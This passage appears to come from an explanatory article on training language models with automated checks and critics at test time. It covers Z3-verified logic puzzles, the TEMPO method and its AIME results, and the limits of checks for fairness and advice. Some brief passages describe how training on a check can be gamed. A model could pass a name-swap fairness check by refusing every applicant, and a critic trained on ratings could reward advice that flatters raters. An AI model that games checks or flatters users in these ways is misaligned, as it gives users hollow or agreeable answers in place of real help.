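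A tool can add much more when it can represent the whole problem. In Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, each character always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which. A verifier translated the statements into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 checked them. Plain majority-vote training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on the checked votes raised it to 78.5%. These puzzles had only two characters, so there were four possible answers. Z3 can solve a correctly translated puzzle by itself, so the check provides almost as much information as an answer key.

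### Labelled questions for a critic

Labelled questions can keep a judge accurate even when no tool can check answers to the test questions. In *TEMPO*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, called a critic, to predict whether a response would turn out to be correct. They first trained the policy and the critic on about 17,000 maths problems with answers, then alternated two steps.

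In the first step, the policy answers labelled questions, and an update reduces the critic's average squared error, (V − I)². V is the critic's prediction, and I is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. In the second step, the policy answers unlabelled test questions and receives the critic's final prediction as its reward. The advantage of each token is

A_t = V(whole response) − V(response up to token t)

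If the critic predicts 0.3 halfway through a response and 0.8 at the end, the halfway token gets an advantage of +0.5. Zhang and colleagues view majority-vote training as the same procedure without the first step, so nothing corrects the reward as the policy changes.

The test questions came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a harder set called BeyondAIME. AIME 2026 was held out from training as a test. Each table cell gives the percentage before test-time training, after majority-vote training and after TEMPO.

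| Model | AIME 2024, average | AIME 2024, any of 8 attempts | AIME 2026, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO3-7B | 33.0 / 40.8 / 51.1 | 56.1 / 45.6 / 61.6 | 26.7 / 22.8 / 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 / 29.0 / 42.7 | 53.0 / 30.0 / 61.1 | 21.9 / 13.8 / 24.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.3 / 53.1 / 65.8 | 69.1 / 56.7 / 73.3 | 38.1 / 31.7 / 38.8 |

On AIME 2024, TEMPO beat the better of two label-free methods, majority voting and EMPO, by about 10 points with each of the three models. Majority voting reduced the share of problems that a model could solve in eight attempts, while TEMPO increased it. But TEMPO's gains of 16 to 24 points on AIME 2024 shrank to between 0.7 and 3.4 on AIME 2026, which means much of the improvement was specific to the questions the models trained on. Majority voting lowered accuracy on AIME 2026 with all three models.

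Labels weren't always an advantage outside maths. For these tests, 12,800 labelled general questions replaced the maths problems. TEMPO raised OLMO3-7B from 46.8% to 68.2% on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, while voting left it at 45.4%. With Qwen3-8B, however, voting scored slightly higher than TEMPO on that test and 3.9 points higher on GPQA-Diamond.

Two further experiments help explain the maths gains. In the first, another 200 steps of training on the labelled problems alone added almost nothing to the score of an OLMO3 model that had stopped improving, while TEMPO added over 15 points, so the gains depended on practice on the test questions. In the second, Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the critic, and the policy improved as before for about 100 steps and then levelled off. They attribute this to the policy's responses becoming unlike those the critic had learnt to score.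 A fixed check can therefore become less useful as the policy changes, unless it is as general as arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number of labels, so their results don't show whether a few hundred would be enough. But even a little supervision can help, as a single labelled case did in Wang and Heckel's clinical experiment.

### Criteria that no program can test

A code interpreter can't check whether a response is fair or gives good advice, and none of these experiments measured either quality. In slides for a 2026 talk, He and colleagues pair open-ended tasks such as creative writing with model-based verifiers, which reintroduces the judge's blind spots.

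Existing text is the most general outside check that He and colleagues describe. A trainer can hide the next part of a document and reward the model for predicting it, or reward reasoning that makes the hidden part easier to predict. For advice, the hidden part might be a doctor's reply to a patient. The reward would favour what doctors usually write, including their common mistakes, and a good reply in different words might receive little reward. Training on text that contains stereotypes would reward the model for reproducing them.

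Another approach converts web material on subjects like law and social science into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check the answers. This tests knowledge that good advice depends on, but not whether the advice suits the person asking. He et al. also describe rewarding a model when it can reconstruct the original input from its own output. This method suits translation better than advice, since a reply can repeat every detail of a question and still be harmful.

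A program could partly check fairness by changing only the applicant's name in a loan question and comparing the two recommendations. The rule that a name shouldn't matter comes from outside the model, but the comparison needs no judge. A model that refuses every applicant would pass, so training on this check alone could lead the model to give everyone the same answer. The check would also miss unfairness based on other details, such as an address.

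People can supply what these checks lack, as physicians did for the HealthBench rubrics. Niu and colleagues list users as one possible source of feedback during deployment. A critic like TEMPO's could learn from human ratings of advice instead of answer keys, but none of the experiments covered here tested this. The frozen-critic result suggests that people would have to keep rating new responses as the policy changed. If the raters preferred advice that agreed with them, the critic would learn that preference.
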